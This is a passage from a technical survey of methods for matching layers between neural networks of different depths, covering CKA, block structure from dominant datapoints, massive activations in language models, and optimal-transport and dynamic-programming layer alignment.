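| Terminal alignment | 0.716 | 0.759 | not applicable |
| Weights from CKA scores | 0.544 | 0.634 | 0.567 |

Relative depth was the second-best method overall and clearly beat the weights based on CKA. This doesn't show that relative depth is better than best-match pairing with CKA, because the CKA rule may have averaged over nearly all the source layers instead of picking out the most similar ones. The rule converts each row of scores into weights with a softmax, so each weight is proportional to the exponential of its score. Scores between 0 and 1 give weights that differ by a factor of at most about 2.7, unless the scores are sharpened first.

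Terminal alignment did as well as relative depth for predicting a smaller model from a larger one, although the two rules can pair very different layers. Between a 32-layer model and a 16-layer one, terminal alignment pairs the smaller model's first layer with layer 17, while relative depth pairs it with layer 1 or 2. On the reverse measure, how often the predicted activation was the nearest neighbour of the true one, relative depth scored 0.918 and terminal alignment 0.874. Good predictions evidently don't require an exact layer match, perhaps because each layer of a residual network retains much of what earlier layers computed.

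Restricting the learned weights to the single strongest source layer made the predictions substantially worse, and keeping several layers was still worse than keeping them all. Part of the benefit of using every layer could come from having more information to predict from. Even so, when models differ in depth, matching a layer to a range of layers seems more realistic than matching it to just one.

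## When many layers of a deep network look the same

Picking the best match only makes sense if one candidate stands out. Suppose forty consecutive layers of a deep network have the same true score against some layer of a shallower one, so their measured scores differ only through sampling error. If the errors are independent, each layer has a 1 in 40 chance of scoring highest, and the best matches from two different samples of inputs are about 13 layers apart on average. In real networks, neighbouring layers share much of their error, and a tiny systematic difference can make the same layer score highest every time. The match then looks stable even though the difference is too small to mean anything.

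One can often predict such ties from the deep network alone. CKA is a cosine, so each score corresponds to an angle between two centered Gram matrices, and angles obey the triangle inequality. If two layers score 0.999 with each other, the angle between them is 2.6 degrees. If a third layer, from any network, scores 0.70 with one of them, it must score between 0.67 and 0.73 with the other. If the two layers score only 0.99 with each other, the range widens to between 0.59 and 0.79. A run of layers that all score very close to 1 with each other will therefore have nearly the same score with any given layer of another network.

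### Repeating the layers of a convolutional network

In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues showed how added depth can create a run of similar layers. They repeated the layers of their plain 10-layer network 2, 4 or 8 times, trained each version on CIFAR-10, and computed linear CKA between all pairs of layers within each version.

| Times each layer appears | Depth | Mean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
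| 1 | 10 | 93.9% |
| 2 | 18 | 94.8% |
| 4 | 34 | 93.7% |
| 8 | 66 | 91.3% |

In the 66-layer network, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. To check whether these layers were still useful, Kornblith and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier on the activations of each layer. The classifiers became more accurate from layer to layer in the shallower networks, but in the 66-layer network their accuracy stopped rising less than halfway through.

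Matching layers by relative depth works poorly for a network like this. It pairs layer 5 of the 10-layer network with layer 33 of the 66-layer one, even though the 10-layer network's classifiers keep improving with depth and the 66-layer network's stop improving before layer 33. Best-match pairing has a different problem. If a layer resembles the deep network's last layer, more than thirty of the deep network's layers match it almost equally well.

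### The checkerboard in residual networks

Kornblith and colleagues found no such run of redundant layers in the residual networks they examined. The similarity matrices had the grid, or checkerboard, pattern described earlier, in which the sums after each residual (skip) connection resemble one another but the layers inside the blocks do not.

A simple model explains the pattern. Let u₁, u₂ and so on be the updates that successive blocks add, so that the sum after block k is u₁ + u₂ + … + uₖ. (This ignores the input to the first block.) Suppose the updates are equally large, uncorrelated with each other, and written to separate features. The Gram matrix of each sum is then the total of the Gram matrices of its updates. For k no larger than m, this gives

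linear CKA between the sums after blocks k and m = √(k/m)

The sums after blocks 20 and 21 score 0.98, and those after blocks 20 and 40 score 0.71. The updates from blocks 20 and 21 score 0, because we assumed they have nothing in common. Real updates overlap and vary in size, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism. But consecutive sums can look almost identical even if every block computes something new.

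By the same formula, the similarity matrix becomes more uniform as the network gets deeper. The similarity between the last two sums is 0.984 in a network of 32 blocks and 0.994 in one of 80. High similarity between neighbouring layers of a residual network is therefore weak evidence that either layer is redundant.

### Block structure and the size of the training set

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, also found runs of near-identical layers in residual networks that were large enough, and named the pattern block structure. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of images with 100 classes. They varied depth from 32 to 164 layers at standard width (up to 224 on CIFAR-100), and varied width by multiplying the number of channels by up to 10 in networks of 14 to 38 layers. For each configuration, they trained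 ten networks from different random weights and computed linear CKA on the test images in small batches. The stated depths count only convolutional layers, but the researchers recorded every intermediate result, so the CKA matrix for the 164-layer network has at least 500 rows.

Small networks showed only the checkerboard. As depth or width increased, a large square of high similarity scores appeared, mostly in the last two of the network's three stages (groups of layers with the same feature map size). The square's size and position varied between training runs. Wide networks without skip connections also had the square, so skip connections can't be the only cause.

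Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether block structure depends on a network's absolute size or on its size relative to the training data. They kept the architecture fixed and cut the training set, with the classes still balanced, and still computed CKA on the full test set. Block structure appeared in narrower and shallower networks than it had with all the data. This is good evidence that relative size matters, because the architecture had not changed. On CIFAR-100, a harder task with the same number of images, networks had to be deeper than on CIFAR-10 before block structure appeared.

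*Tracing Representation Progression* (2025) found a similar contrast in an image Transformer, DeiT-S, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and on the much larger ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the upper layers formed a plateau of high similarity, while on ImageNet the representation kept changing throughout the network. The study also computed the cosine between an image's activation vectors at two layers, averaged over images, and this followed the same trend as CKA. This simpler measure works within one Transformer because all layers have the same width and the skip connections keep their features roughly aligned, but it does not work between separately trained networks.

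When two networks of different depths learn from the same data, the deeper one is more likely to have block structure, so the problem tends to affect its side of the comparison more.

### How one component produces the block

Linear CKA weights each pair of principal components by the product of their variances. If the first component of each layer holds nearly all the variance, the other terms hardly count, and the score reduces to

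CKA ≈ ⟨u₁, v₁⟩²

where u₁ and v₁ are now the normalized first components of the two layers. Nguyen and colleagues found that this describes the layers inside a block. Their first component explained most of the variance, and it stayed nearly the same from layer to layer.

The first component doesn't need to hold nearly all the variance to have this effect. Suppose it holds half, and the other half is spread evenly over 50 directions, with 0.01 of the variance in each. If two layers share the first component exactly and have nothing else in common, their score is

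0.5² / (0.5² + 50 × 0.01²) = 0.98

The mean squared canonical correlation for the same two layers is 1/51, or 0.02, because CCA counts all 51 directions equally. Two layers can therefore have a CKA of 0.98 and still differ in half of their variance and in 50 of their 51 directions.

Three observations support this account of the block. A matrix of squared cosines between the layers' first components looked much like the CKA matrix, but only in networks with block structure. Removing the first component from every layer nearly eliminated the block. In networks without a block, the same removal left the CKA matrix mostly unchanged, so it doesn't simply break up whatever pattern is present.

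### Are the layers in a block redundant?

Nguyen and colleagues also trained linear classifiers, or probes, on every layer. Probe accuracy rose steadily with depth in networks without block structure, but barely improved inside a block. Probes on the activations just before and just after each skip connection gave different results. They conclude from this difference that the skip connections help preserve the representation through the block.

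They then deleted residual blocks one at a time from the end of each stage, leaving the skip connections in place. Deletions in the middle stage had little effect on test accuracy in networks with block structure, but accuracy fell in networks without it. The size of the drop appeared to depend on how large and distinct the block structure was in that training run. This test is stronger than a similarity score because it changes the network and measures the effect on its output.

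The layers inside the block remained nonlinear, however. Their ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, were active about as often as those elsewhere in the network. Each layer still transformed its input, but the changes added little that a linear classifier could use.

Researchers now use similarity between layers to shrink language models. *Sliding-Window Merging for Compacting Patch-Redundant Layers in LLMs* (2025) uses CKA to find layers to merge. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) uses cosine similarity to group similar layers, which need not be adjacent, and then fuses each group. In four of its thirteen models, including Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, the method switched to CKA because the cosine grouping was degenerate under a criterion based only on the similarity matrix. The choice of index can change which layers look interchangeable, even within one model.

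### Blocks in different networks do not match

Nguyen and colleagues compared networks with the same architecture but different starting weights, and found that small networks matched well. For two 38-layer networks of standard width, the similarity matrix comparing one network's layers with the other's looked much like the matrix comparing layers within either network. In larger networks, layers outside the block still resembled their counterparts to some extent, but layers inside it differed greatly between training runs.

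Nguyen and colleagues found a similar result when they compared wide networks with deep ones of similar accuracy. Layers at about the same relative depth corresponded when the networks had no block structure, but layers within a block did not resemble those of the other network.

For the layers in a block, the best-match search therefore selects the highest of many low scores. A row or column of the similarity matrix can be flat because all the candidates score high, so any of them could be the match, or because they all score low, so there may be no match. Reporting only the position of the best match hides both problems.

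Networks of different shapes also differed in their outputs. Nguyen and colleagues extended ResNet-50, a standard network for ImageNet, by making its third stage either deeper or wider. Accuracy was almost the same, at 78.00 and 77.97 percent, but the two versions differed significantly on 419 of the 1,000 classes, compared with about 50 expected by chance at the threshold they used. The differences were small. On scenes and structures, for example, the wider networks reached 74.9 percent and the deeper ones 74.6 percent. The CKA matrices in the study come from the CIFAR networks, so these results don't show whether block structure is related to the differences in output.

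### A few images behind the block

The component was surprisingly different from one network to the next, given how stable it was within each. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced it to a small number of images. When they projected each test image's activations onto the first component, most values were small, but some were orders of magnitude larger than the median. The same images, which they call dominant datapoints, had these large values throughout the block.

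The dominant images in each network looked alike. In one 164-layer network they had blue backgrounds, and in another, trained from different starting weights, they had white ones. Networks trained on Patch Camelyon, a set of tissue scans, responded to features such as a clear pink background or large dark spots. To test whether the background was responsible, Nguyen and colleagues filled a whole image with the colour of a dominant image's top left pixel. These plain images produced even larger activations than the originals. Solid blue strongly activated the network whose dominant images had blue backgrounds but solid white did not, and the reverse was true for the other network.

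They then left the dominant images out of the CKA calculation. Without the top 10 percent, the block disappeared in all three training runs of the 164-layer network that they examined. In one run, leaving out the top 1 percent was enough.

So few images can have this effect because their activations are so large. Suppose 1 percent of the images have activations of length 10, all in the same direction, and the rest have activations of length 1. The variance along that direction is about 0.01 × 10², or 1, and the total variance of the other images is also about 1. The first component therefore holds half of the variance, though it mostly just indicates which images are dominant. This is the case worked out above, where sharing only the first component gave a CKA of 0.98.

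Suppose a second network has the same proportions but responds to a different 1 percent of the images. The two networks' first components are then almost uncorrelated, so their CKA is only about 0.02 even if they agree perfectly on the other 50 directions. Despite the low scores between blocks, the networks may therefore differ mainly in which background colour produces large activations, and may represent most images similarly.

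The block of high scores in the CKA matrix depends on a small share of the images, whereas probe accuracy is averaged over all of them, so the high scores alone can't explain why the probes stopped improving. Training probes and deleting layers provide separate evidence that the layers do little, and a similarity matrix can't replace those tests.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared CKA with linear, cosine and RBF kernels. The linear kernel produced the strongest blocks. The cosine kernel, which ignores the size of the activations, separated dominant images from the rest, and the RBF kernel treated each dominant image as far from every other image. The three kernels gave quite different similarity matrices in large networks, but similar ones in a small network without block structure. Leaving out the dominant images removed the large blocks under every kernel. A clear disagreement between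 linear and RBF CKA is therefore an easily computed sign that a few inputs may be dominating the result.

Block structure forms early in training. In a 110-layer network, the first component explained most of the variance after about 30 training steps, and the overall pattern changed little after epoch 20 of 300. The dominant images kept changing long after that. Two checkpoints of one network can therefore have blocks of the same shape but a low similarity score.

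### Dominant activations in language models

In a blog post with the same title as the 2020 paper, Nguyen (2021) raised the open question of whether block structure occurs outside image classification. Language models have a close counterpart in massive activations, which are values in a few features that far exceed the rest. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that once a massive activation emerges at a particular layer, the affected token's activation vector keeps nearly the same direction and length through the following layers, and that its direction is similar across inputs. This resembles the component that passes unchanged through a block in an image network.

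In *LastOPD*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a comparison between models of different depths. Qwen3-1.7B-Base has 28 layers with 2,048 features each, and Qwen3-4B has 36 layers with 2,560. In these two models and three others, the largest feature was 32 to 83 times the size of the median one. They computed linear CKA for every pair of layers, using the same sampled tokens from 200 texts as rows.

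Similarity scores in the middle of the matrix averaged 0.98 and differed little between candidate layers. Best-match pairing matched layers 1 to 15 of the smaller model all to layer 6 of the larger one. Pairing by relative depth would have spread them from about layer 1 to layer 19. The last four layers of the smaller model were matched to layers 34 and 35.

Removing the 1 percent of features with the largest activations (20 in the smaller model and 25 in the larger) moved the best matches closer to the diagonal but didn't fully restore a correspondence. Layers 16 to 26 of the larger model were still not the best match for any layer of the smaller model, and the two models' last layers scored only 0.38. The massive features account for much of the uniformity, but the models seem to differ in other ways too.

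Massive activations don't always make the similarity matrix nearly uniform. Yang and colleagues compared two 28-layer models from the same lineage, JustRL-1.5B and R1-Distill-1.5B. Both had massive activations, largely in the same features, yet their matrix showed a clear diagonal averaging 0.983. A large feature affects linear CKA only if it varies from token to token, because centering removes any constant part. It is therefore more informative to check how much of the variance the first few principal components explain than to look for large values.

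The blocks in the two Qwen models scored high with each other, while those in separately trained image networks scored low, plausibly because two models are more likely to share dominant tokens than dominant images. If both Qwen models produce massive activations at the same tokens, such as the first token of a text, their first components will agree. In the image networks, the dominant images had different background colours from one run to the next.

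This may also help explain why Wolfram and Schein found clear diagonals where CKA studies of language models have found blocks. Mutual k-NN gives every text equal weight, so a dominant 1 percent of the texts contributes only 1 percent of the average. They also recorded only the last token, which leaves out any massive activations earlier in the text.

### What each remedy discards

Every way of removing a block also removes information.

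| Remedy | Effect on the block | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Remove each layer's first component | Nearly eliminates it in image networks | The direction of greatest variance, whatever it represents |
| Leave out dominant examples | Eliminates it in image networks | The inputs that produce the largest activations |
| Remove the largest 1 percent of features | Partly restores the diagonal in the Qwen pair | Everything those features represent, for all tokens |
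| Use CCA or mutual k-NN | Reduces the weight of one large component | Relative variance (CCA) or distances beyond the nearest neighbours (mutual k-NN) |
| Train the network differently | Reduces or eliminates it | The original network, since the comparison now concerns another one |

Removing the first component can reverse a result. In the earlier example of four photographs, layer X had the features 3a and b, layer Y had 3a and c, and layer Z had 3c and b. Linear CKA was 0.99 between X and Y and 0.01 between X and Z. Without their first components, X and Z have only b and Y has only c, so the score falls to 0 between X and Y and rises to 1 between X and Z. This may be an improvement if a stands for background colour, but if a stands for the difference between dogs and cars, the calculation has removed the network's main distinction.

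Leaving out dominant examples loses less, because every feature and most inputs remain. But someone has to identify those examples at a particular layer of a particular network. Nguyen and colleagues used layer 300 of the 164-layer network. Two networks being compared may each have their own dominant examples, and a fair test would leave out both sets. The resulting score then applies only to the remaining inputs.

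The large features in language models also appear to matter for performance. Yang and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen model to imitate both the activations and the next-token predictions of the larger one, pairing layers by relative depth. The trained model solved 55.6 percent of a set of mathematics problems. When they excluded the largest features from the activations to be imitated, it solved 45.3 percent. The drop is large, though each figure comes from a single run.

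Changing how a network is trained can remove the block of similar layers without altering the activations afterwards. Nguyen and colleagues removed it by adding a penalty whenever a layer's first principal component explained more than 20 percent of the variance. Accuracy rose from 77.8 to 79.2 percent for a 56-layer network trained on 6 percent of the CIFAR-10 training images, and from 94.4 to 94.5 percent for a 164-layer network trained on all of them. Shake-Shake regularization, which randomly mixes parallel branches of the network, also removed the block at every size tested. Randomly altering the colours of the training images reduced it, as did starting from a network trained on other data or using batches of 16 images instead of 128.

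Networks trained with the penalty, with Shake-Shake or from pretrained weights were also more similar across training runs. This suggests that the block had been hiding or replacing structure that the networks could share. Nguyen and colleagues warn that these interventions may change networks in other ways, so the small gains in accuracy don't prove that block structure is harmful.

For networks that are already trained, the safest approach is to compute the similarity matrix with and without the dominant examples or components and compare the matches. A match that appears in both matrices doesn't depend on those examples or components. If many layers still have nearly the same score, the data support a range of possible matching layers, and the width of that range should be reported with the result.

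## Aligning all layers at once

Matching each layer separately to its most similar layer in the other network gives results that depend on which network one starts from. It can also leave some layers unmatched, and it doesn't produce a single similarity score for the two networks. Several methods avoid these problems by choosing all the matches together. Each has to assume something about how the layers correspond, and that assumption partly determines the result.

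### Multi-level optimal transport

Optimal transport finds the cheapest way to move goods from suppliers to customers when each supplier's stock and each customer's demand are fixed. In *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, Shah and Khosla (2025) apply it first to the neurons of two layers and then to the layers of two networks. Their method, MOT, has four steps.

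1. Take one layer from each network. The cost of matching two neurons is 1 minus the correlation between their activations over the inputs. If the layers have n and m neurons, each neuron of the first supplies a weight of 1/n and each neuron of the second receives 1/m. The total cost of the cheapest plan measures how different the layers are. Layers of equal width get a one-to-one matching of neurons, and otherwise the plan splits some neurons between several partners.
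2. Do this for every pair of layers, which fills a table of costs with L rows and M columns.
3. Find the cheapest plan for the layers. Each layer of the first network supplies 1/L, and each layer of the second receives 1/M. If C is the table of costs and P the plan, the plan minimizes the sum of P × C over all cells.
4. Reconstruct each layer of the first network as a weighted average of the layers it is matched with, after rearranging their neurons according to step 1. On inputs held out from the fitting, correlate each neuron's reconstructed activations with its real ones. The score for the two networks is the average over neurons and then over layers.

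Suppose network A has two layers, network B has three, and step 2 gives these costs:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| A2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Each of A's layers has to supply 1/2, and each of B's has to receive 1/3. B1 is 0.8 closer to A1 than to A2, so A1 supplies all of B1's third. A1 sends its remaining 1/6 to B2, because B2 is 0.1 closer to A1 than to A2, whereas B3 is 0.6 closer to A2. A2 supplies the rest.

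| | B1 | B2 | B3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/2 |
| A2 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Total | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The plan splits B2 equally between A's two layers, and its total cost is 0.033 + 0.067 + 0.083 + 0.067 = 0.25. Matching each of A's layers separately would pair A1 with B1 and A2 with B3, leaving B2 unused, at an average cost of 0.15. Including B2 therefore adds 0.1 to the cost. In step 4, the reconstruction of A1 is two thirds B1 and one third B2.

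The plan and its total cost are the same whichever network comes first. However, the score Shah and Khosla report measures how well B's layers reconstruct A's, and reconstructing B's from A's would generally give a different score.

### What the equal totals force

Only one plan with equal totals keeps the layers in order. It fills B's layers from first to last, using up A1 before it starts on A2, as in the example. This plan follows relative depth, since A1 covers the first half of B and A2 covers the second half. Shah and Khosla report that their plans for language models have a strong diagonal, although nothing in the method imposes one. The costs determine whether early layers match early layers, but if the matches are in order, the totals alone make them proportional.

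The totals also force each layer of a shallower network to spread over several layers of a deeper one. Llama-3.2 1B has 16 layers and Llama-3.2 3B has 28. Each layer of the smaller model supplies 1/16, and no layer of the larger one can receive more than 1/28, so every layer of the smaller model has at least two partners. Shah and Khosla interpret this spreading as a sign that deeper models divide a computation into more steps. The spreading isn't evidence for this, because the totals require it, but the fact that the partners are neighbouring layers is informative.

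Requiring equal totals rules out some plausible correspondences between layers. Wolfram and Schein found that the first 15 to 20 layers of two language models generally match one to one, even when one model is much deeper. With 32 and 80 layers, equal totals would instead require each layer of the smaller model to cover 2.5 layers of the larger one from the start.

Redundant layers cause a more serious problem. Suppose A has two layers with a cost of 0.7 between them, and B is a copy of A with the last layer repeated.

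| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| A2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

Both of A's layers have a perfect match in B. But A1 supplies 1/2 and B1 can receive only 1/3, so the remaining 1/6 goes to a copy of A2, and the total cost is 0.12 instead of zero. The plan in the first example is also optimal here, so one can't tell from the plan alone whether B2 lies between A's two layers or repeats the second.

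The distortion grows with the number of redundant layers. In the 66-layer convolutional network described earlier, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. In a comparison with the 10-layer network, these layers would have to receive more than half of the total weight, the equivalent of more than five of the ten layers, even if only the tenth layer resembled them.

Unequal weights would avoid this. *BERT-EMD* (2020) uses transport to train a small language model to imitate the layers of a larger one, and it gives every layer a separate weight. One could then give a run of forty near-identical layers little more total weight than a single layer, but the result would depend on how the weights were chosen.

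### How much comes from mixing layers

Shah and Khosla tested MOT on four language models from the Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5 families. They ran 2,552 prompts through each model, averaged the activations over tokens, and held out 20 percent of the prompts for scoring. The table includes three comparisons that use the same neuron matching and one that uses linear regression.

| Models | MOT | Random layers | Strongest partner only | Separate best match | Separate linear prediction |
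|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B and Llama 3B | 0.558 | 0.510 | 0.502 | 0.505 | 0.737 |
| Qwen 0.5B and Qwen 3B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.467 | 0.477 | 0.848 |
| Qwen 0.5B and Llama 1B | 0.522 | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.511 | 0.848 |
| Qwen 0.5B and Llama 3B | 0.531 | 0.513 | 0.498 | 0.524 | 0.694 |
| Llama 1B and Qwen 3B | 0.432 | 0.411 | 0.345 | 0.380 | 0.841 |
| Llama 3B and Qwen 3B | 0.383 | 0.374 | 0.338 | 0.346 | 0.784 |

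MOT scores higher than separate best matching for all six pairs. But random assignment also beats separate best matching for four of them, even though it shuffles the rows of the layer plan, giving each layer the partners chosen for another layer. The reconstruction still averages several layers, and averaging raises the score even when no individual layer is a better match. If two predictions each correlate 0.50 with a neuron's activations and 0.60 with each other, their average correlates 0.56 with the activations.

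The other columns suggest that this mixing matters more than the choice of layers. Keeping only the strongest partner in each row of the plan lowers the score by 0.047 on average, and MOT then does worse than separate best matching for every pair. Shuffling the layers while keeping the mixing lowers the score by only 0.022. A fairer comparison would let separate matching average its best two or three layers as well. Shah and Khosla also give no measure of uncertainty for the language models, so it is hard to know whether the smallest gain over separate matching, 0.007, would hold on a different split of the prompts.

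Linear prediction scores much higher than MOT for all six pairs, as expected, because fitting the best weighted sum of a layer's neurons is far more flexible than matching neurons. But Shah and Khosla found that the layers it selected showed no clear order. A high reconstruction score therefore doesn't guarantee a sensible layer map, so the map should be tested separately.

They measured this with a score for how close a plan lies to the diagonal. The score is 1 minus the average distance in relative depth between matched layers, with each network's layers spaced evenly from 0 to 1. A plan that ignored depth would score about 0.65. MOT scored between 0.83 and 0.96. Separate matching scored 0.93 for the two Llama models and 0.80 for the two 3B models, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for the other four pairs. Joint matching therefore recovered the order of the layers where separate matching had lost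 it, although it added little for the two Llama models.

Equal totals make more sense when the two systems have the same number of parts and each part should have one counterpart. The optimal plan is then a one-to-one matching. Shah and Khosla tested this on brain scans of four people who viewed the same 1,000 images, treating seven regions of the visual cortex as layers. MOT matched every region to the same region in the other person for all six pairs of people. Separate matching was nearly as good, with diagonal scores of 0.98 for four pairs and 0.93 for two. With seven regions, 0.98 means that one region was matched one place away from its counterpart. Requiring every region to be used once corrected these errors with almost no loss in reconstruction quality (0.244 against 0.245 for one pair).

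### Allowing for rotation

Matching neurons misses similarities between layers that are rotated versions of each other. Suppose one layer has a neuron for a text's length and another for its language, and a second layer has neurons for their sum and their difference. The two layers contain the same information, but no neuron in one correlates above 0.71 with any neuron in the other, so the best neuron matching gives a distance (one minus the correlation) of 0.29. Transformers often have this problem, because the activations that pass between blocks have no preferred axes.

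Shah and Khosla therefore add a rotation R for each pair of layers, with Q as the plan for the neurons, and minimize

‖XR − YQᵀ‖²_F

The method alternates between finding the best neuron plan for a fixed rotation and finding the best rotation for a fixed neuron plan. The rotation step uses the same singular value decomposition as Procrustes distance. The resulting errors become the costs for the layer plan.

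MOT and separate matching were both tested on ten pairs of image Transformers from the DINOv2 and ViT-MAE families, using 20,000 images. Without rotation, MOT scored higher than separate matching for only five pairs, and its average score was slightly lower (0.37 against 0.40). With rotation, MOT averaged 0.70 and separate matching 0.45. For ViT-MAE Base and ViT-MAE Huge, rotation raised MOT's score from 0.149 to 0.788.

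The gap of 0.25 probably exaggerates the benefit of joint matching. Separate matching with rotation had a diagonal score of exactly 0.50 for all ten pairs, the same score that results if every layer is matched to the other network's first layer, or if every layer is matched to its last. This may be because the matching minimizes a squared difference without correcting for the size of the activations, so one layer with small activations could be the closest match for every layer. Requiring equal totals prevents this because no layer can receive more than its share. Unlike in the language models, mixing contributed little here, since keeping only the strongest partner still gave an average of 0.68.

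The method also takes a lot of computation. Matching the neurons of two layers with n neurons each takes on the order of n³ log n operations. For the earlier example of language models with 32 and 80 layers, if n is 8,192, n³ alone adds up to about 1.4 quadrillion over all 2,560 pairs, while linear CKA needed about 3 trillion multiplications. Shah and Khosla left rotation out of their main language-model comparison because of the computation it requires. Sampling neurons is one way to reduce it. In a test on one pair of language models, keeping a random 10 percent of the larger model's neurons still gave a score of nearly 0.5 with rotation.

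### Keeping the layers in order

Another approach matches layers in order but lets the deeper network have unmatched layers. *On Cross-Layer Alignment for Model Fusion of Heterogeneous Neural Networks* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) uses it in CLAFusion, a method for combining the weights of two networks with different depths. Each layer of the shallower network is matched to a different layer of the deeper one. The first hidden layers of the two networks are always matched to each other, as are the last. Among all matchings that meet these constraints, CLAFusion picks the one with the highest total linear CKA between matched layers.

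For networks with 32 and 80 layers, there are more than 10²¹ possible maps. Dynamic programming finds the best one without listing them. Let S(i, j) be the lowest cost of matching the first i layers of the shallower network to layers among the first j of the deeper one, and let C(i, j) be the cost of matching layer i with layer j. The best map either skips layer j or matches it with layer i, so

S(i, j) = the smaller of S(i, j − 1) and S(i − 1, j − 1) + C(i, j)

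Filling in this table takes about 32 × 80 steps, and tracing the choices backwards gives the map. For network A and its copy with a repeated last layer, the map pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B3, and skips B2. The total distance between the paired layers is zero.

The rule about first and last layers can exclude the match with the lowest total cost. Dang Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which one network has hidden layers of 5, 4, 3 and 1 neurons and the other has hidden layers of 3, 2 and 1. The cost of a pair is the squared difference in size. Their method matches the second network's layers to those with 5, 3 and 1 neurons, at a total cost of 5. Matching them to the layers with 4, 3 and 1 neurons would cost only 2, but the rule forbids it. The rule may be harmless in networks of one family, but it assumes that neither network has extra layers at its ends.

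One test of layer maps was to transfer the weights of a ResNet-18 into a ResNet-34 and then combine the two networks. On CIFAR-10, the combined network had an accuracy of 61.3 percent before further training, compared with 18.3 percent under an earlier rule for matching layers. After further training, the accuracies were almost the same, at 93.9 and 93.7 percent. On CIFAR-100, the accuracies before further training were 12.6 and 5.1 percent.

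This kind of test is useful because it measures what happens to a working network when the map changes. But here it provides little evidence about CKA, because the method aligned residual blocks within each stage, and a ResNet-18 has only two blocks per stage. If the rule about first and last layers applies within each stage, as the method's definition implies, it determines both matches regardless of the similarity scores. The paper's CKA formula also subtracts each example's mean over the neurons, instead of each neuron's mean over the examples, so as written it isn't standard linear CKA.

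*Training-Free Cross-Architecture Merging for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses a procedure close to dynamic time warping, an algorithm for aligning two recordings of the same words spoken at different speeds. It traces a path through the matrix of linear CKA scores from the pair of inputs to the pair of final layers. Each step moves forward by one layer in either network or in both, and the path with the highest total score gives the alignment. A step that moves forward in only one network has a penalty proportional to

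|i/L_A − j/L_B|

which is the difference in relative depth between layer i of one network and layer j of the other. The alignment therefore assumes that matches lie near equal relative depth, and the strength of the penalty determines how far they can depart from it.

The penalty is close to zero near equal relative depth, and every cell on the path adds its CKA score to the total. Stepping through one network and then the other usually gives a higher total there than stepping through both at once, because it adds two scores instead of one. When all layers are highly similar, longer paths therefore tend to score higher, whether or not the extra pairs are good matches. Ordinary time warping doesn't have this tendency because it minimizes a sum of distances.

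*Contravariance Theory* (2026) observes that networks of different depths often appear to have individual features that match at nearby but not identical depths, which it calls depth warping. Its theory also covers cases where different aspects of one feature's behaviour match different features in the other network, possibly in different layers. The feature then matches a group of features, which is a reason not to require a single partner for each layer.

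### Networks as paths

Another approach uses the order of the layers without pairing them. In *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations*, Lange, Kwok and colleagues (2022) convert each CKA score to an angle and use it as the distance between two layers. Each layer is then a point on a high-dimensional sphere, and a network is a path from the pixels towards the correct labels. For each layer, they measure the distance from the pixels, the distance to the labels, and how far along the shortest route between the two the layer lies.

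One study compared residual networks of different depths and widths on 1,000 test images from CIFAR-10. The curves nearly coincided when its measurements were plotted against relative depth. In VGG networks, which are convolutional networks without skip connections, progress towards the labels depended much more on absolute depth. A rule based on relative depth, or a transport plan with equal totals, therefore suits some architectures better than others.

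Matching curves don't establish Lange and colleagues' conclusion that the residual networks follow roughly the same path, because two layers can have the same distances from the pixels and from the labels without resembling each other. Similarly, two cities at the same latitude are the same distance from the North Pole and the same distance from the South Pole, but they can be on opposite sides of the Earth.

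In their other results, successive steps along a path were nearly at right angles, and for every 0.1 radians a block moved towards the labels, it moved about 0.3 radians in other directions. Most of the change from layer to layer therefore doesn't appear in the progress curves. Two layers with clearly different distances can't match closely, but two with equal distances may still differ.

### Merging layers before comparing networks

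The last approach compares networks without a layer map. Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, merge several layers of each network into one table and compare the two tables. They use a technique from diffusion geometry, which studies the shape of a dataset through random walks between its examples.

1. For each chosen layer, compute the centered Gram matrix K of the N examples. Each row of K sums to zero.
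2. Multiply K by a positive number α and add 1/N to every entry. Each row now sums to 1. The method uses the largest α that leaves no entry negative, so each row is a list of probabilities for moving from one example to another. Such a table is a Markov matrix.
3. Multiply the Markov matrices of the chosen layers together. The product describes a walk that takes one step according to each layer.
4. Apply the CKA formula to the two networks' products.

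With a single layer from each network, the result is ordinary CKA, because centering removes the added 1/N and normalization removes α.

The four photographs from earlier show what merging keeps. Layer X responds strongly to the subject and weakly to the time of day, and layer Y responds strongly to the subject and weakly to the place. With α at 0.1, X gives these probabilities of moving from one photograph to another:

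- 0.5 for staying at the same photograph
- 0.45 for moving to the one with the same subject
- 0.05 for moving to the one taken at the same time of day
- 0 for moving to the one taken in the same place

Y gives the same numbers with time and place swapped. Multiplying the two matrices gives 0.4525 for any two photographs with the same subject (including a photograph paired with itself) and 0.0475 for any other pair. The product doesn't reflect time of day or place, because each is represented in only one of the two layers.

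In general, the product of the Markov matrices is a matrix with 1/N in every entry plus a multiple of the product of the centered Gram matrices K. The cross terms vanish because the rows and columns of each K sum to zero. Merging therefore favours structure that all the chosen layers share. Khandait and Gerken justify this by treating layers as several views of the same content, each with independent noise. They acknowledge that this is an idealization, since each layer computes its activations from the previous one. For some tests, they choose layers that are some distance apart.

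Merging also increases the weight of large components relative to small ones. In X, the subject has nine times the weight of the time of day. Merging two identical copies of X raises the ratio to 81, and merging four raises it to 6,561. In a network with block structure, where one component already accounts for much of the variance in many layers, merging those layers would produce a representation with little besides that component.

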